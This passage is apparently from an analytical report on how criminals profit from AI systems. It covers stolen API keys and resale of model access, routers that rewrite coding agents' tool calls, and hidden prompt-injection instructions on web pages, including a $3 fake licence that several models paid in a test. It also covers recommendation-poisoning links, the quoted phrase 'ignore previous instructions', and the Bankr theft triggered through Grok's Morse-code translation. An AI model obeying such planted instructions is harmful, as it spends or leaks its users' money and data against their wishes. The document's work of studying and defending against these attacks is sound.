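A criminal would also need access to the model. A hospital would probably let only its staff use a model trained on patient notes, so an outsider would first need a staff member's password. Stealing a password is a conventional attack, and the same password may open the patient records themselves, which are complete and up to date.

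Conventional thieves already demand money for such records. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Cyberattacks Automating Theft and Extortion Across Critical Sectors* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to help break into at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers. He took medical and financial records and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid, typically demanding $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The victims may have paid less or nothing.

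Extortion avoids two of the obstacles to selling text that a model has memorised, because the criminal needs no outside buyer and the victim can check the records against its own files. Such an attack is most plausible where a company has trained a chatbot on client files and opened it to the public, since anyone can then query it without breaking in.

If one such chatbot in 20 leaks enough real records to frighten its owner, and one frightened owner in four pays $75,000, each attempt brings in about $940 on average. That is profitable if queries and labour cost $200, but breaking into a company's systems could bring in more. Gambit confirmed 27 breaches in a campaign of 105 attacks over six days, or roughly one in four. If break-ins at similar companies succeeded that often, and the demand and the share of owners paying were the same, each attempt would bring in about $4,700. The true gap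 could be smaller, because online shops may be easier to break into than law firms and the 1 in 20 is a guess. An intruder also gets the whole database, whereas a leaky chatbot gives out a few fragments that its owner could dismiss as made up.

A company can avoid this risk by keeping client files out of training and having the chatbot look them up when a query requires them. The model then has no client files to memorise, though an attacker may try to make the chatbot reveal the live records instead.

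## Stealing access keys and reselling model access

A criminal can sell access to a model without copying it. Businesses usually reach commercial models with an access key, a long string of characters that their software sends with every request so that the provider knows whom to charge. Anyone who has the key can use the model, and the provider bills the key's owner. Thieves steal these keys and sell cheap access to the models. This is a conventional attack, since a stolen key works the same way for any online service that charges by use.

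The cloud security company Sysdig described the crime in May 2024 under the name LLMjacking (LLM stands for large language model). Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, reported that intruders had used stolen cloud credentials to reach Anthropic's Claude models at the account owner's expense. They also ran a proxy, a program that passes other people's requests to a model, which suggested that they had customers. Sysdig estimated that an undetected attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day, and larger actual losses came later.

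### From a found key to a paying customer

Some thieves find keys that programmers accidentally left in published code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMjacking* (2026) covers thefts that Google's Mandiant division investigated that year. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), one group collected keys from public code and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. More often, the thieves got in with a stolen cloud credential. In several cases, they turned on AI services that the victim had switched off.

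Other companies run models on servers left open to the internet. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign that Pillar Security observed between December 2025 and January 2026. One set of machines searched for open servers and another tested them. A marketplace then resold access to more than 30 model providers for cryptocurrency or PayPal payments. Decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions, but these were only attempts. By the end of January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign with different aims.

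A stolen key is unreliable to resell because its owner may cancel it at any moment, so resellers pool many keys. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes a proxy that held 55 keys for DeepSeek's models alone and spread requests among them so that no owner saw an alarming bill. Sellers had access to DeepSeek's R1 model the day after its release. By 2026, Google saw some groups specialise in break-ins while others ran "LLM Mixers", its name for services that pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers.

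Attacks on the models themselves play a small part in this trade. Some people trick a company's customer-support chatbot into writing code for them, and Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, lists unprotected support bots among resellers' sources. But Google found that LLMjacking groups instead target the key or server behind the chatbot.

### What access costs, and who buys it

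Published prices vary widely. Tom's Hardware reports research by Zilan Qian on Chinese resellers who offer Claude at up to 90% off. Lenhard found an even cheaper package, which offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $60), according to a passage skybrian quotes in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*. That is about 2 cents on the dollar, though the passage gives 13 cents, apparently from mistaking yuan for dollars.

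| Seller | Price | Source of the access |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace that Pillar observed | 40–60% below official prices | Other people's open servers |
| Jet Night, an underground subscription service | About $60 a month for unlimited use, against $100–250 for a comparable legitimate plan | Stolen keys |
| Chinese resellers in Qian's research | Up to 90% below official prices | Free credits, corporate discounts, shared subscriptions, some stolen cards |
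| Package that Lenhard found | About 98% below official prices | Not stated |

A low price doesn't prove that the access is stolen. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists several sources that may be legal, such as unused quotas and educational discounts. Google believes that Jet Night could profit at $60 only by using stolen keys. But Qian found resellers splitting a $200 subscription among dozens of people, which would cost $8 each for 25 people. Google also traced stolen keys to Jet Night, which is better evidence against it than the price.

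Many customers want discounted access and have no interest in other crimes. Dark Reading mentions people who want sexual images or school essays, and people in Russia, Iran and China who use the proxies to get around national bans on ChatGPT. Criminals buy access too, and some Chinese model developers have used resellers to collect answers for distillation.

These customers could use free open-weight models, but many evidently prefer to pay for a better one. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* (2026), a forum post, reports that the most reputable Chinese resellers charge $7.50 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 costs $4.20, yet the post describes it as struggling to compete. A thief who copies a model has to sell the copy before free models catch up, whereas someone with stolen keys can switch to the newest model.

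### The victim's loss and the thief's income

The largest published loss comes from the Jet Night case. Someone who supplied the service with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left one company with nearly $1 million in charges. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* warns that costs can reach six figures in six minutes. Even in the Jet Night case, charges averaged only about $2,000 a minute, and at that rate they would take about 50 minutes to reach $100,000.

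The seller earned far less than the victim lost. A $60 monthly subscription works out to about 67 cents for eight hours. If Jet Night had 10,000 subscribers, an invented figure, it would have taken in about $6,700 in that time, less than 1% of the victim's bill. Customers on an unlimited plan have no reason to economise, and the seller doesn't pay for what they use. Victims' bills are a poor guide to how much criminals earn.

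The account's owner receives the bill, though the provider may cancel it. If it does, the provider bears the computing cost, which is presumably lower than the list price. If the reseller opened the account with a stolen card or a free trial, the loss falls on the AI company or a bank from the start.

### Why this pays better than copying

The profit formula from the opening section shows why criminals prefer stolen access to a stolen model.

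| Term | Reselling stolen access | Copying a model to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | Thousands of keys, tested automatically | One model at a time |
| Chance of success (p) | Low for each key, but known within seconds | Uncertain until training ends |
| Value taken (V) | Whatever use the key allows before its owner cancels it | A copy that is probably worse than the original |
| Share kept (c) | About 2% to 60% of list price, judging by published discounts | Whatever a wary buyer will pay |
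| Cost per attempt (m) | Almost nothing | A large volume of queries |
| Fixed cost (F) | A server and free software | Computing power and skilled engineers |
| Expected penalty (L) | Low for many sellers, but uncertain | Uncertain, with few known cases |

Setting up a resale operation costs little because the software already exists. Willison notes that resellers mostly use one-api and its offshoot new-api, legitimate open-source programs for distributing requests across many keys. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 1.25 million downloads of new-api.

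Suppose, with invented figures, that a thief tests 1,000 keys at a cent each and 2% of them work. Each working key provides $2,000 of use at list price before its owner cancels it, so the 20 keys provide $40,000. If he sells that use at 90% off, he takes in $4,000 and keeps $3,490 after paying for the tests and a $500 server. He would still make $290 at the 98% discount in Lenhard's example. By contrast, the criminal who copied a model in the earlier example spent $900,000 and lost $700,000 of it.

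The calculation leaves out the thief's time and assumes that he has enough customers to use the access before he loses it. Someone who is good at finding keys can avoid having to find customers by supplying an established service that already has subscribers.

Cashing out is also easier than in bank fraud. A reseller of model access takes nothing from the victim's bank account, so he doesn't need money mules. His customers pay him willingly. Some may reverse a PayPal payment when the service fails, but he can ask for cryptocurrency.

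For someone with stolen cloud credentials, the best alternative to reselling model access is often cryptojacking, or using the victim's computers to mine cryptocurrency. It earns money slowly but may go unnoticed for longer. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Google sells cloud security as well as AI models, so it has some commercial interest in the warning, but the reasoning is sound as long as buyers keep paying. A thief can also search the same account for data to steal, as one intruder in Google's investigation did, although a sudden $100,000 bill may alert the victim before the search is finished.

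### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft has tried to punish the sellers. According to teiss, it discovered in July 2024 that outsiders were abusing its Azure OpenAI service, and it moved to seize a website at the centre of the operation. Security Affairs reports that Microsoft filed suit in Virginia that December against ten unidentified people. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025) named four of the alleged developers, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139.

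Members allegedly collected customers' credentials from public sources. Microsoft divides the group into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who often made sexual images of celebrities. The tools also helped users get around the service's safety rules, so buyers got something an ordinary subscription doesn't offer.

These are a company's allegations in a civil suit, which can take a defendant's money and website but can't send him to prison. An American court also has little power over someone in Iran. The case probably raised the expected penalty for sellers in countries that cooperate with American courts, but Google later found that the trade was still growing in 2026.

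### When the seller can control the buyer's agent

Customers of these services send every request to the seller, who passes it to a model and returns the answer. Engineers call a service that does this a router. Many routers are legitimate, and developers use them to reach several companies' models through one account. Encryption protects a request on its way to the router and again on its way to the model but, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the router itself holds everything as readable text.

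A student who wants help with an essay mainly risks having the seller read it. Someone running an agent risks more, because the agent acts on the model's answers. When a coding agent needs to install a program, the model sends back a tool call, an instruction that the agent's software carries out. A dishonest seller can use its router to change the instruction so that the agent installs the seller's program instead, with the developer's permissions. This is also a conventional attack, because the model's answer was correct and the router changed it in transit.

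In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for routers that do this. They bought access to 28 routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and in shops hosted by Shopify, and collected another 400 free ones from public online communities.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the test. The researchers connected a coding agent to each router in an isolated environment and gave it realistic programming tasks. They ran every instruction that came back and watched for unexpected network connections or file changes. They also sent cloud credentials through the routers and put a small amount of cryptocurrency in a test wallet to see whether anyone would use them.

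| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into the agent's instructions | 1 | 8 |
| Led to use of a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency from the test wallet | 0 | 1 |

Two of the free routers hid their tampering. One waited until it had handled 50 requests, so a shorter test would have missed it. The other tampered only when the agent was running without human approval on a project in one of two programming languages. Other routers may have had triggers that the researchers never set off, so the count of nine is a minimum for this sample.

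The sample came from the least regulated part of the market and mostly from Chinese-language sites, so the results don't apply to well-known routing companies or to routers that businesses run for themselves. The paid sample was also so small that one bad router in 28 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%, even if the researchers had chosen the routers at random. The table also doesn't show that paying protects a buyer's credentials, because a sample of 28 would contain no cases of misuse about 30% of the time even if paid routers led to misuse as often as free ones.

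The 17 credential cases are also hard to attribute to particular sellers. A reseller may buy access from a wholesaler, who buys it from somebody else, and each of them can read the traffic. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) notes that any of them could have leaked the credential. The researchers used a stricter rule for altered instructions, counting a case only if they saw a command or software package that an attacker controlled.

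The test wallet lost less than $50, according to Crosley. Daniel Frances, who writes about cryptocurrency, reproduces a post in which Shou, one of the researchers, claimed that a router had drained $500,000 from a client's wallet. The study's measured results do not include that theft. If confirmed, it would show that a router can steal a large sum from one victim, which the test could not show.

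### Traffic that arrives by itself

Liu and colleagues also tested whether they could see strangers' traffic without selling anything. They leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups that router operators use. Other people ran 100 million tokens through it, including more than seven sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

They then set up poorly protected relays as decoys, and outsiders began sending traffic through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was set to carry out commands without its user's approval. The researchers could have changed those commands, and the users would probably never have known their requests were passing through the decoys.

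These sessions are stronger evidence of opportunity than the nine bad routers, because the people in them had not chosen the researchers' service. They don't show how many operators take the opportunity. A seller who robs regular customers risks losing their business. Suppose he earns $60,000 a month from 1,000 subscribers, and one in 100 exposes a credential that would bring him $5,000. Robbing all ten would earn him $50,000, less than a month's subscriptions, and he might lose the business. He has much less reason to hold back if his supply of stolen keys is about to run out, or if he gives access away free. He could also rob only the richest customers, which would make the thefts harder to trace to him.

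Buyers can limit the damage by requiring approval for commands and blocking downloads from unfamiliar sources. In the researchers' own simulated tests, a filter of this kind stopped every altered command and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones, but an attacker who knew how the filter worked got past it every time. Liu and colleagues want model providers to sign their answers digitally, so an agent could detect any change before acting. A signature would not stop a router from copying passwords, because the router sees them before the provider does.

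## Hidden instructions on web pages aimed at AI agents

A dishonest router changes a model's answer after the model has produced it. An attacker can also influence the answer as the model produces it, by leaving instructions on a web page for an agent to read. This model-level attack is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never contacts the model, and the user's own agent fetches the attacker's text.

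Most of the hidden instructions that researchers have found on web pages are jokes, advertising, or attempts by site owners to keep AI systems away. In theory, the technique also suits criminals well, because one page can target every agent that visits with almost no extra effort, and an agent with a payment card could send them money directly.

### How the attack works

Suppose a programmer has given her agent a card for small purchases and asks it to fix an error in her code. The agent searches the web and finds a page that seems to explain the error. The visible text looks like ordinary documentation, but the page's author has also written, in white text on a white background, that the fix requires a paid licence, and has included a payment link.

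The agent's software downloads the page and combines its text with the developer's rules and the programmer's request into one long input for the model. Nothing in that input reliably separates her instructions from a stranger's. If the model treats the hidden paragraph as part of the job, it sends a tool call to make the payment, and the agent's software carries it out. The programmer may not notice until she reads her card statement.

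The attack succeeds only if the agent finds the page, its software keeps the hidden text, the model complies, and the agent can pay without asking anyone. Developers try to keep the model from complying by marking web text as untrusted and by training models to put the user's instructions first. According to *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, such training reduces known attacks only to some extent.

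### What two searches of the web found

In April 2026 Google described a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, whose monthly copies of the web hold two to three billion pages each. Google's researchers first looked for phrases typical of these attacks, and most of the initial matches came from articles about prompt injection. They used Gemini to judge whether each phrase was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand.

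Many of the genuine cases were pranks, such as an invisible request that AI assistants change their tone. Some site owners wanted to improve AI summaries of their pages, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business. One owner tried to lure unwelcome agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data or delete files, but Google thought most of these were experiments or pranks. It saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet "productionized" them.

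Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Google expects more attacks, and more sophisticated ones, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and automation is making attacks cheaper.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) provide the missing counts for an earlier month. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 copy of the web and confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. They added 3,312 instructions from two services that index internet-connected servers, and sorted all the instructions by apparent purpose.

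| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, for example by making it print random numbers | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Keeping personal or copyrighted material out of AI systems | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, site or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Some instructions had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total of 15,387. None of the categories covers payment theft, although a few attempts could be among the unclear cases. Most of the instructions stay online for a long time. Of the pages the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection. That fits site owners with a lasting grievance better than it fits scammers, whose pages tend to disappear quickly.

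The two searches agree, but they are not independent. Both used the same archive, which leaves out most social media, and both looked for stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". A scam that presents a payment as a routine step might contain no such phrase. A criminal could also show the instructions only to agents and give the archive's crawler a page without them.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often the instructions work by having 13 models summarise web pages containing 100 of them, in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. Closed commercial models followed the instructions in 0.6% of runs. Small open models followed them 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was invisible to people. These rates measure only whether an instruction changed a summary. Nearly all the instructions were blunt commands to drop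 the task, and none of the models had a way to spend money.

### Pages that ask for money

Security companies have found a few pages with more obviously criminal aims. In four of the twelve cases that Unit 42 describes, the attacker sought a payment. One tried to get agents to buy a subscription, another to make a donation, and a third to buy a $45 pair of running shoes. The fourth instructed them to send $5,000 through PayPal.

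It is hard to tell how serious these attempts were. A demand for $5,000 would exceed the spending limit of any sensibly configured agent, and could easily be a joke. The hidden text on the shoe page warned the agent it would fail a test if it didn't buy immediately. This may have been a trick to hurry the agent, or the page may really have been a test.

Researchers at Forcepoint, another security company, found ten injected instructions on live sites. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* lists their aims as financial fraud, destroying data, stealing access keys and disabling services. It treats shared wording across several sites as a sign of organisation, but this is weak evidence because people copy these instructions from one another even when they aren't trying to gain anything. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' much larger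 collection.

Scam advertising offers criminals a clearer way to profit from hidden instructions. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. The scammer repeated the message in several languages and encodings, presumably hoping that one version would work.

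This scammer doesn't need an agent that can make payments, because people who want the glasses pay him directly, as they would have before AI reviewers existed. The injection only has to get his advertisement past a check, much as a blurred logo gets a phishing page past a detector. As an invented example, suppose he submits 100 advertisements, each approved one earns him $200, and the hidden text gets five more of them approved. He makes an extra $1,000 for an afternoon's work. However, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad reviewer in actual use.

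### The $3 licence

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026 by Zscaler, which sells web security, is the most detailed account of an attempt to take an agent's money. It describes a site posing as the documentation for a library, a package of ready-made code that programmers add to their own. The site's author filled it with search terms about installation problems so that agents would find it.

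The page's author claimed in hidden text that an error would go away once the agent bought a $3 developer licence. The author repeated the claim in the structured data that sites provide for search engines. Some agents may trust this data more than ordinary text. The agent could pay by card through Stripe or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page displayed a fake licence key, so an agent might well tell its user that it had solved the problem.

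Zscaler built its own agent with tools for browsing and paying, and sent it to the page running on each of 26 models. Four paid: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. The agent ran in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. The test shows that the page could deceive some models, but not how many agents outside the laboratory visited it or how many of those could pay.

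The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet offers a partial check because its transactions are public. It had received larger payments, but SC Media reported that none matched the sum the site requested. Zscaler suggests that the attacker may have used the same wallet for earlier scams. Card payments would not appear in the wallet, so some agents may have paid through Stripe without leaving a public trace. No victim has been confirmed, whereas attackers did get money out in the Bankr wallet thefts of May 2026.

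Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media he suspected the attacker kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. The low price also means the attacker needs many victims.

Zscaler traced the page to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site. One of those sites is the shoe page that Unit 42 reported in March, so the two companies were partly describing the same operation. Adding their cases together would exaggerate how many people are attempting this.

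### How many visits it takes to recover $150

Criminals may soon be able to rent tools that build such pages for them. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers on closed criminal forums advertise injection tools from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Calendar invitations are awkward for defenders because some calendars add them automatically, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings could read the instructions before its user has opened anything.

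Proofpoint describes the tools as experimental and considers it debatable whether an agent would process the hidden text in one of the PDFs. The advertisements show that somebody hopes to sell these tools, but they don't show that buyers make money with them, because the seller collects $150 whether or not any agent follows the hidden instructions.

Suppose a criminal rents a tool for one month and uses it to make a page like the one Zscaler found. He needs 50 payments of $3 to recover $150. If 1% of the agents that visit are able to pay, and 4 in 26 of those comply, the number of visits he needs is

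50 ÷ (0.01 × 4/26) = 32,500

That is nearly 1,100 agent visits a day for a month. The 1% is an assumption, and the 4 in 26 comes from Zscaler's test, which counted every model equally, however many people use it. The true rate could be far lower if most agents that can pay run on the 22 models that didn't pay, or higher if many run on Gemini 3 Flash.

The rates from the summary test give a rough idea of how much this matters, although that test involved different instructions and no payments.

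| Share of paying-capable agents that comply | Visits needed to recover $150 |
|---|---|
| 4 in 26 (Zscaler's payment test) | 32,500 |
| 8% (small open models reading plain text) | 62,500 |
| 0.6% (closed commercial models) | About 830,000 |

All three results leave out the criminal's time, the cost of the website, card fees and refunds. He also has to compare the scam with other crimes, and to match the $1,000 profit from the stolen logins in the opening example, he would need about 250,000 visits even at the most favourable rate. Larger payments or more agents with wallets would reduce that number.

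The same page can also make money from people. The site that Zscaler found showed human visitors the same $3 charge, with the same two ways to pay. If one person in 650 paid, 32,500 human visitors would bring in the same $150 as 32,500 agents. Proofpoint speculates that criminals in general have too little incentive to change their methods much while deceiving people still works so well. Proofpoint sells protection against attacks of this kind, so it has no obvious reason to play down the danger.

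But a scammer who already has a page for human victims doesn't need to rent anything. He can add a hidden paragraph in a few minutes, and any payment from an agent is extra income. As with the second Internet Explorer 7 exploit, this takes almost no extra work, which could explain why a few criminals are already trying prompt injection despite little sign that it makes money. It also means that a growing number of malicious pages would be poor evidence of growing profits.

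### Why advertisers got there first

Businesses already spend money to appear near the top of search results, and an AI assistant's recommendation is similarly valuable to them. A company that gets one has no cash-out problem, because the customer buys its product. It can also target any chatbot that gives advice, while the licence scam works only on agents that can make payments.

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) documents how some companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their web pages. Clicking it opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants now keep notes about their users between conversations, so a single click could influence advice the reader asks for weeks later.

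Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some requests came from health and finance sites, where biased advice could do serious harm. The most aggressive inserted whole paragraphs of marketing copy into the assistant's memory.

This is prompt injection rather than data poisoning, despite Microsoft's name for it, because it does not change the model's training data. It also differs from the hidden text described above because the instruction is in a link that the user clicks. A careful reader could see it by hovering over the button.

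The method costs very little. Free software adds the buttons to a website, and its promoters call it an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means raising a site's position in search results). Suppose 1,000 people click a company's button, the assistants of 50 of them store the instruction, and one of those 50 people later buys something because of it. If the sale earns $300 and setting up the button took $50 of an employee's time, the company is $250 better off. By comparison, on the assumptions used above, the licence scammer would earn $4.62 from 1,000 agent visits.

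The sales figures in that example are invented, and Microsoft did not measure whether any company gained customers. It found that the method's success varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce some of the reported behaviour in its own assistant, Copilot. Competition would also reduce the benefit, because if five rival firms all get the same assistant to save them in its memory as the best source, none gains much. Similarly, a hundred attackers who guess the same passwords have to split the money.

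The web searches suggest the same order of events. Khodayari and colleagues found promotional instructions on 139 sites and attempts to steal data on only 10. Most of the promotional instructions praised a product or called for citations or positive reviews. The researchers also found 48 instructions meant to help job candidates get past automated screening.

Criminals who already have something to promote can use the advertisers' method. Unit 42 found a site impersonating a popular betting platform, with footer text urging AI systems to recommend it as the only trusted source. Zscaler found a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site instructed models to rank that site first in answers to questions such as whether DeBank is safe.

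Zscaler also tested the fake DeBank site on 26 models. None was fooled when the real site was among the pages they had to judge. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. An assistant that searches the web will often find a well-known brand's real site too, which makes the attack less likely to work. But the potential return per victim is much larger than in the licence scam. A person who trusts a fake cryptocurrency site and loses $500 brings the criminal about as much as 167 agents paying $3 each.

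## The Bankr wallet thefts of May 2026

On 4 May 2026 a trading bot called Bankr followed an instruction in a chatbot's public post and sent a stranger about $175,000 in cryptocurrency. Unlike the $3 licence scam, this attack had a confirmed victim and a payment anyone could look up. Crowdfund Insider's *DeFi and Crypto Ecosystem Faces Considerable Threats from Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls it the first documented case of prompt injection draining a live wallet.

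Two weeks later somebody took money from 14 more Bankr wallets. The evidence points more towards stolen keys, although several news reports described the second theft as a repeat of the first.

### A wallet that took orders from posts

Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences, including in posts on the social network X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), a Bankr developer known as 0xDeployer said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet.

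That rule is reasonable for a person's account, but Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also had an account with a wallet. Grok replies in public to people who tag it, so anyone who could get it to write a particular sentence could send commands to its wallet, which held at least three billion units of a token called DRB.

The wallet also needed permission to make transfers. Bankr granted this permission to wallets that held its club membership, an NFT (a unique digital token that one wallet can send to another). CryptoSlate says the attacker found the membership already in Grok's wallet. But a report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* both say the attacker sent it there, which would mean he gave the wallet the permission he then used to empty it.

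The attacker posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it. Grok's reply tagged Bankr's bot and contained a plain English instruction to send the tokens. The bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and made the transfer. The attacker's post has since disappeared, so outsiders can't check its exact wording or whether it contained other tricks.

Morse code may have helped the instruction get past a filter. It also made the request look harmless, since the attacker had only asked Grok to translate a sentence.

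The security company SlowMist blamed Bankr more than Grok. According to BitcoinWorld's summary of its analysis, *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*, Bankr turned Grok's words directly into a payment without properly checking who was asking or whether the owner intended it. 0xDeployer said an earlier version of the Bankr bot ignored all replies from Grok, but this safeguard was missing from the latest rewrite.

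This was a model-level attack, but Grok did roughly what a translator should do, and the worst mistake was in the ordinary software that acted on the translation. Programs without any AI have similar flaws. QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026), a newsletter from a company that audits cryptocurrency software, describes a theft of $3.78 million from users of New Market Trading later that month. A program there checked a name that the caller had typed in instead of checking who was calling. The thief made nearly 22 times as much as was taken in the attack through Grok.

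### Why most of the money came back

The attacker seems to have planned to keep the money. According to Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*, he moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them almost immediately, and his X account went dark within minutes.

But anyone can see every transfer on a blockchain, the shared record on which a cryptocurrency runs. The record doesn't normally show the wallet owner's legal name, though people can often connect a wallet to an online identity. In this case the second wallet was linked to a readable username.

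0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds came back. SlowMist put the share at 80–88%, paid in ether and a digital dollar called USDC after negotiations. It said the parties treated the rest as an unofficial bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. A group called the DRB Task Force rejected that description and called the incident outright theft. It said the attacker offered to return 80% only after the token's community had obtained his personal details, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

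Bankr and the task force each had an interest in their own version. Bankr looked better if a researcher of sorts had found a flaw and returned most of the money. The task force, for its part, was still discussing the remaining 20%. Its account fits the attacker's behaviour better, because someone who wants to report a flaw has no obvious reason to sell the tokens and disappear.

A recovery of 80% is unusual. According to another report carried by MEXC (2026), victims of cryptocurrency thefts in May recovered $9.38 million of $68.3 million, or about 14%. That average depends heavily on a few large thefts, but it suggests that a thief who hid his identity better would probably have kept much more of Grok's money.

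### What the thief earned

Estimates of the stolen tokens' value range from about $155,000 to $204,000, partly because the prices of small tokens change quickly. SlowMist estimated $174,570. On that estimate, the attacker made $34,914 before costs if he kept 20%, or $20,948 if he returned 88%.

His costs were probably small. He needed an X account, some time to study Bankr, and perhaps a membership to give away. He didn't need to train a model, rent many computers or buy stolen data. Suppose he spent $1,000, including the value of his time. If he had expected to keep a fifth of the money, as he did after the settlement, the attempt would have been worth making with at least a 3% chance of success. If he had expected to keep all of it, a 0.6% chance would have been enough.

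The theft also avoided the delays and selling problems that make other attacks on models unattractive. Grok's attacker received tokens he could sell immediately, and he didn't need money mules because no bank could reverse the blockchain transfer.

The victim was also easy to find, because the wallet's balance was public and its owner was one of the best-known accounts on X. Finding a victim is usually the hard part for the targeted attackers Herley describes.

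The attacker's profit was limited mainly by the number of attempts, N in the profit formula, because each success alerts the company, which can then close the gap for everyone. Bankr soon blocked commands from Grok again, more strictly than before, and pointed users to a setting that stops the bot from acting on X replies. This attacker had found only one rich wallet with one missing check. He also faced some risk of prosecution, L in the formula, and returning most of the money may not have removed it.

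Other AI agents had given away cryptocurrency before, but MEXC points out that those cases involved bounties. Someone who wins a contest to talk an agent out of its funds can keep the prize openly, without facing a penalty or trouble cashing out. Those are two of a thief's main obstacles, so such contests can show that a model is easy to persuade but provide little evidence of whether a thief could profit.

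### The 14 wallets

On 19 May Bankr announced on X that an attacker had gained access to 14 Bankr wallets. It stopped all trades and transfers and promised to reimburse the victims.

Reports of the losses are hard to reconcile. The Merkle (2026) put the total at $170,000 or more, while Bitcoinist (2026) said that some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet. If even one wallet lost that much, either the other 13 lost only about $1,500 each on average or the total was higher than $170,000. Yu Xian, SlowMist's founder, identified three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000. Some of that money may have come from other thefts, so it isn't a reliable measure of what Bankr's users lost.

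Yu's post is also the main source for the claim that the attacker had again exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr. In the post, which The Merkle reproduces, Yu attributes this explanation to a reply from Bankr's X account. The company publishes announcements from that account, but its trading bot also uses it to answer users. A language model may therefore have written the explanation, when many articles about the first theft were already online. Yu added that the attack appeared to target Grok and Bankr, but gave no further evidence in the post.

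According to The Merkle, the second attacker used encoded messages such as Morse code. No other account of the second theft confirms this detail, which may have been carried over from the first theft.

The other explanation is that the attacker had the wallets' private keys, the secret numbers that authorise payments. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, said he saw no sign that anybody else had logged in to his Bankr account. Bitcoinist took this to suggest stolen keys, but it is weak evidence because the first attacker hadn't logged in to Grok's account either.

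Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets, create new ones with fresh keys on a clean device, and check their computers and phones for malware. This advice hints that Bankr suspected stolen keys, since new keys would do little good if the bot were still carrying out forged orders. But Bankr was still investigating at the time and may simply have been cautious.

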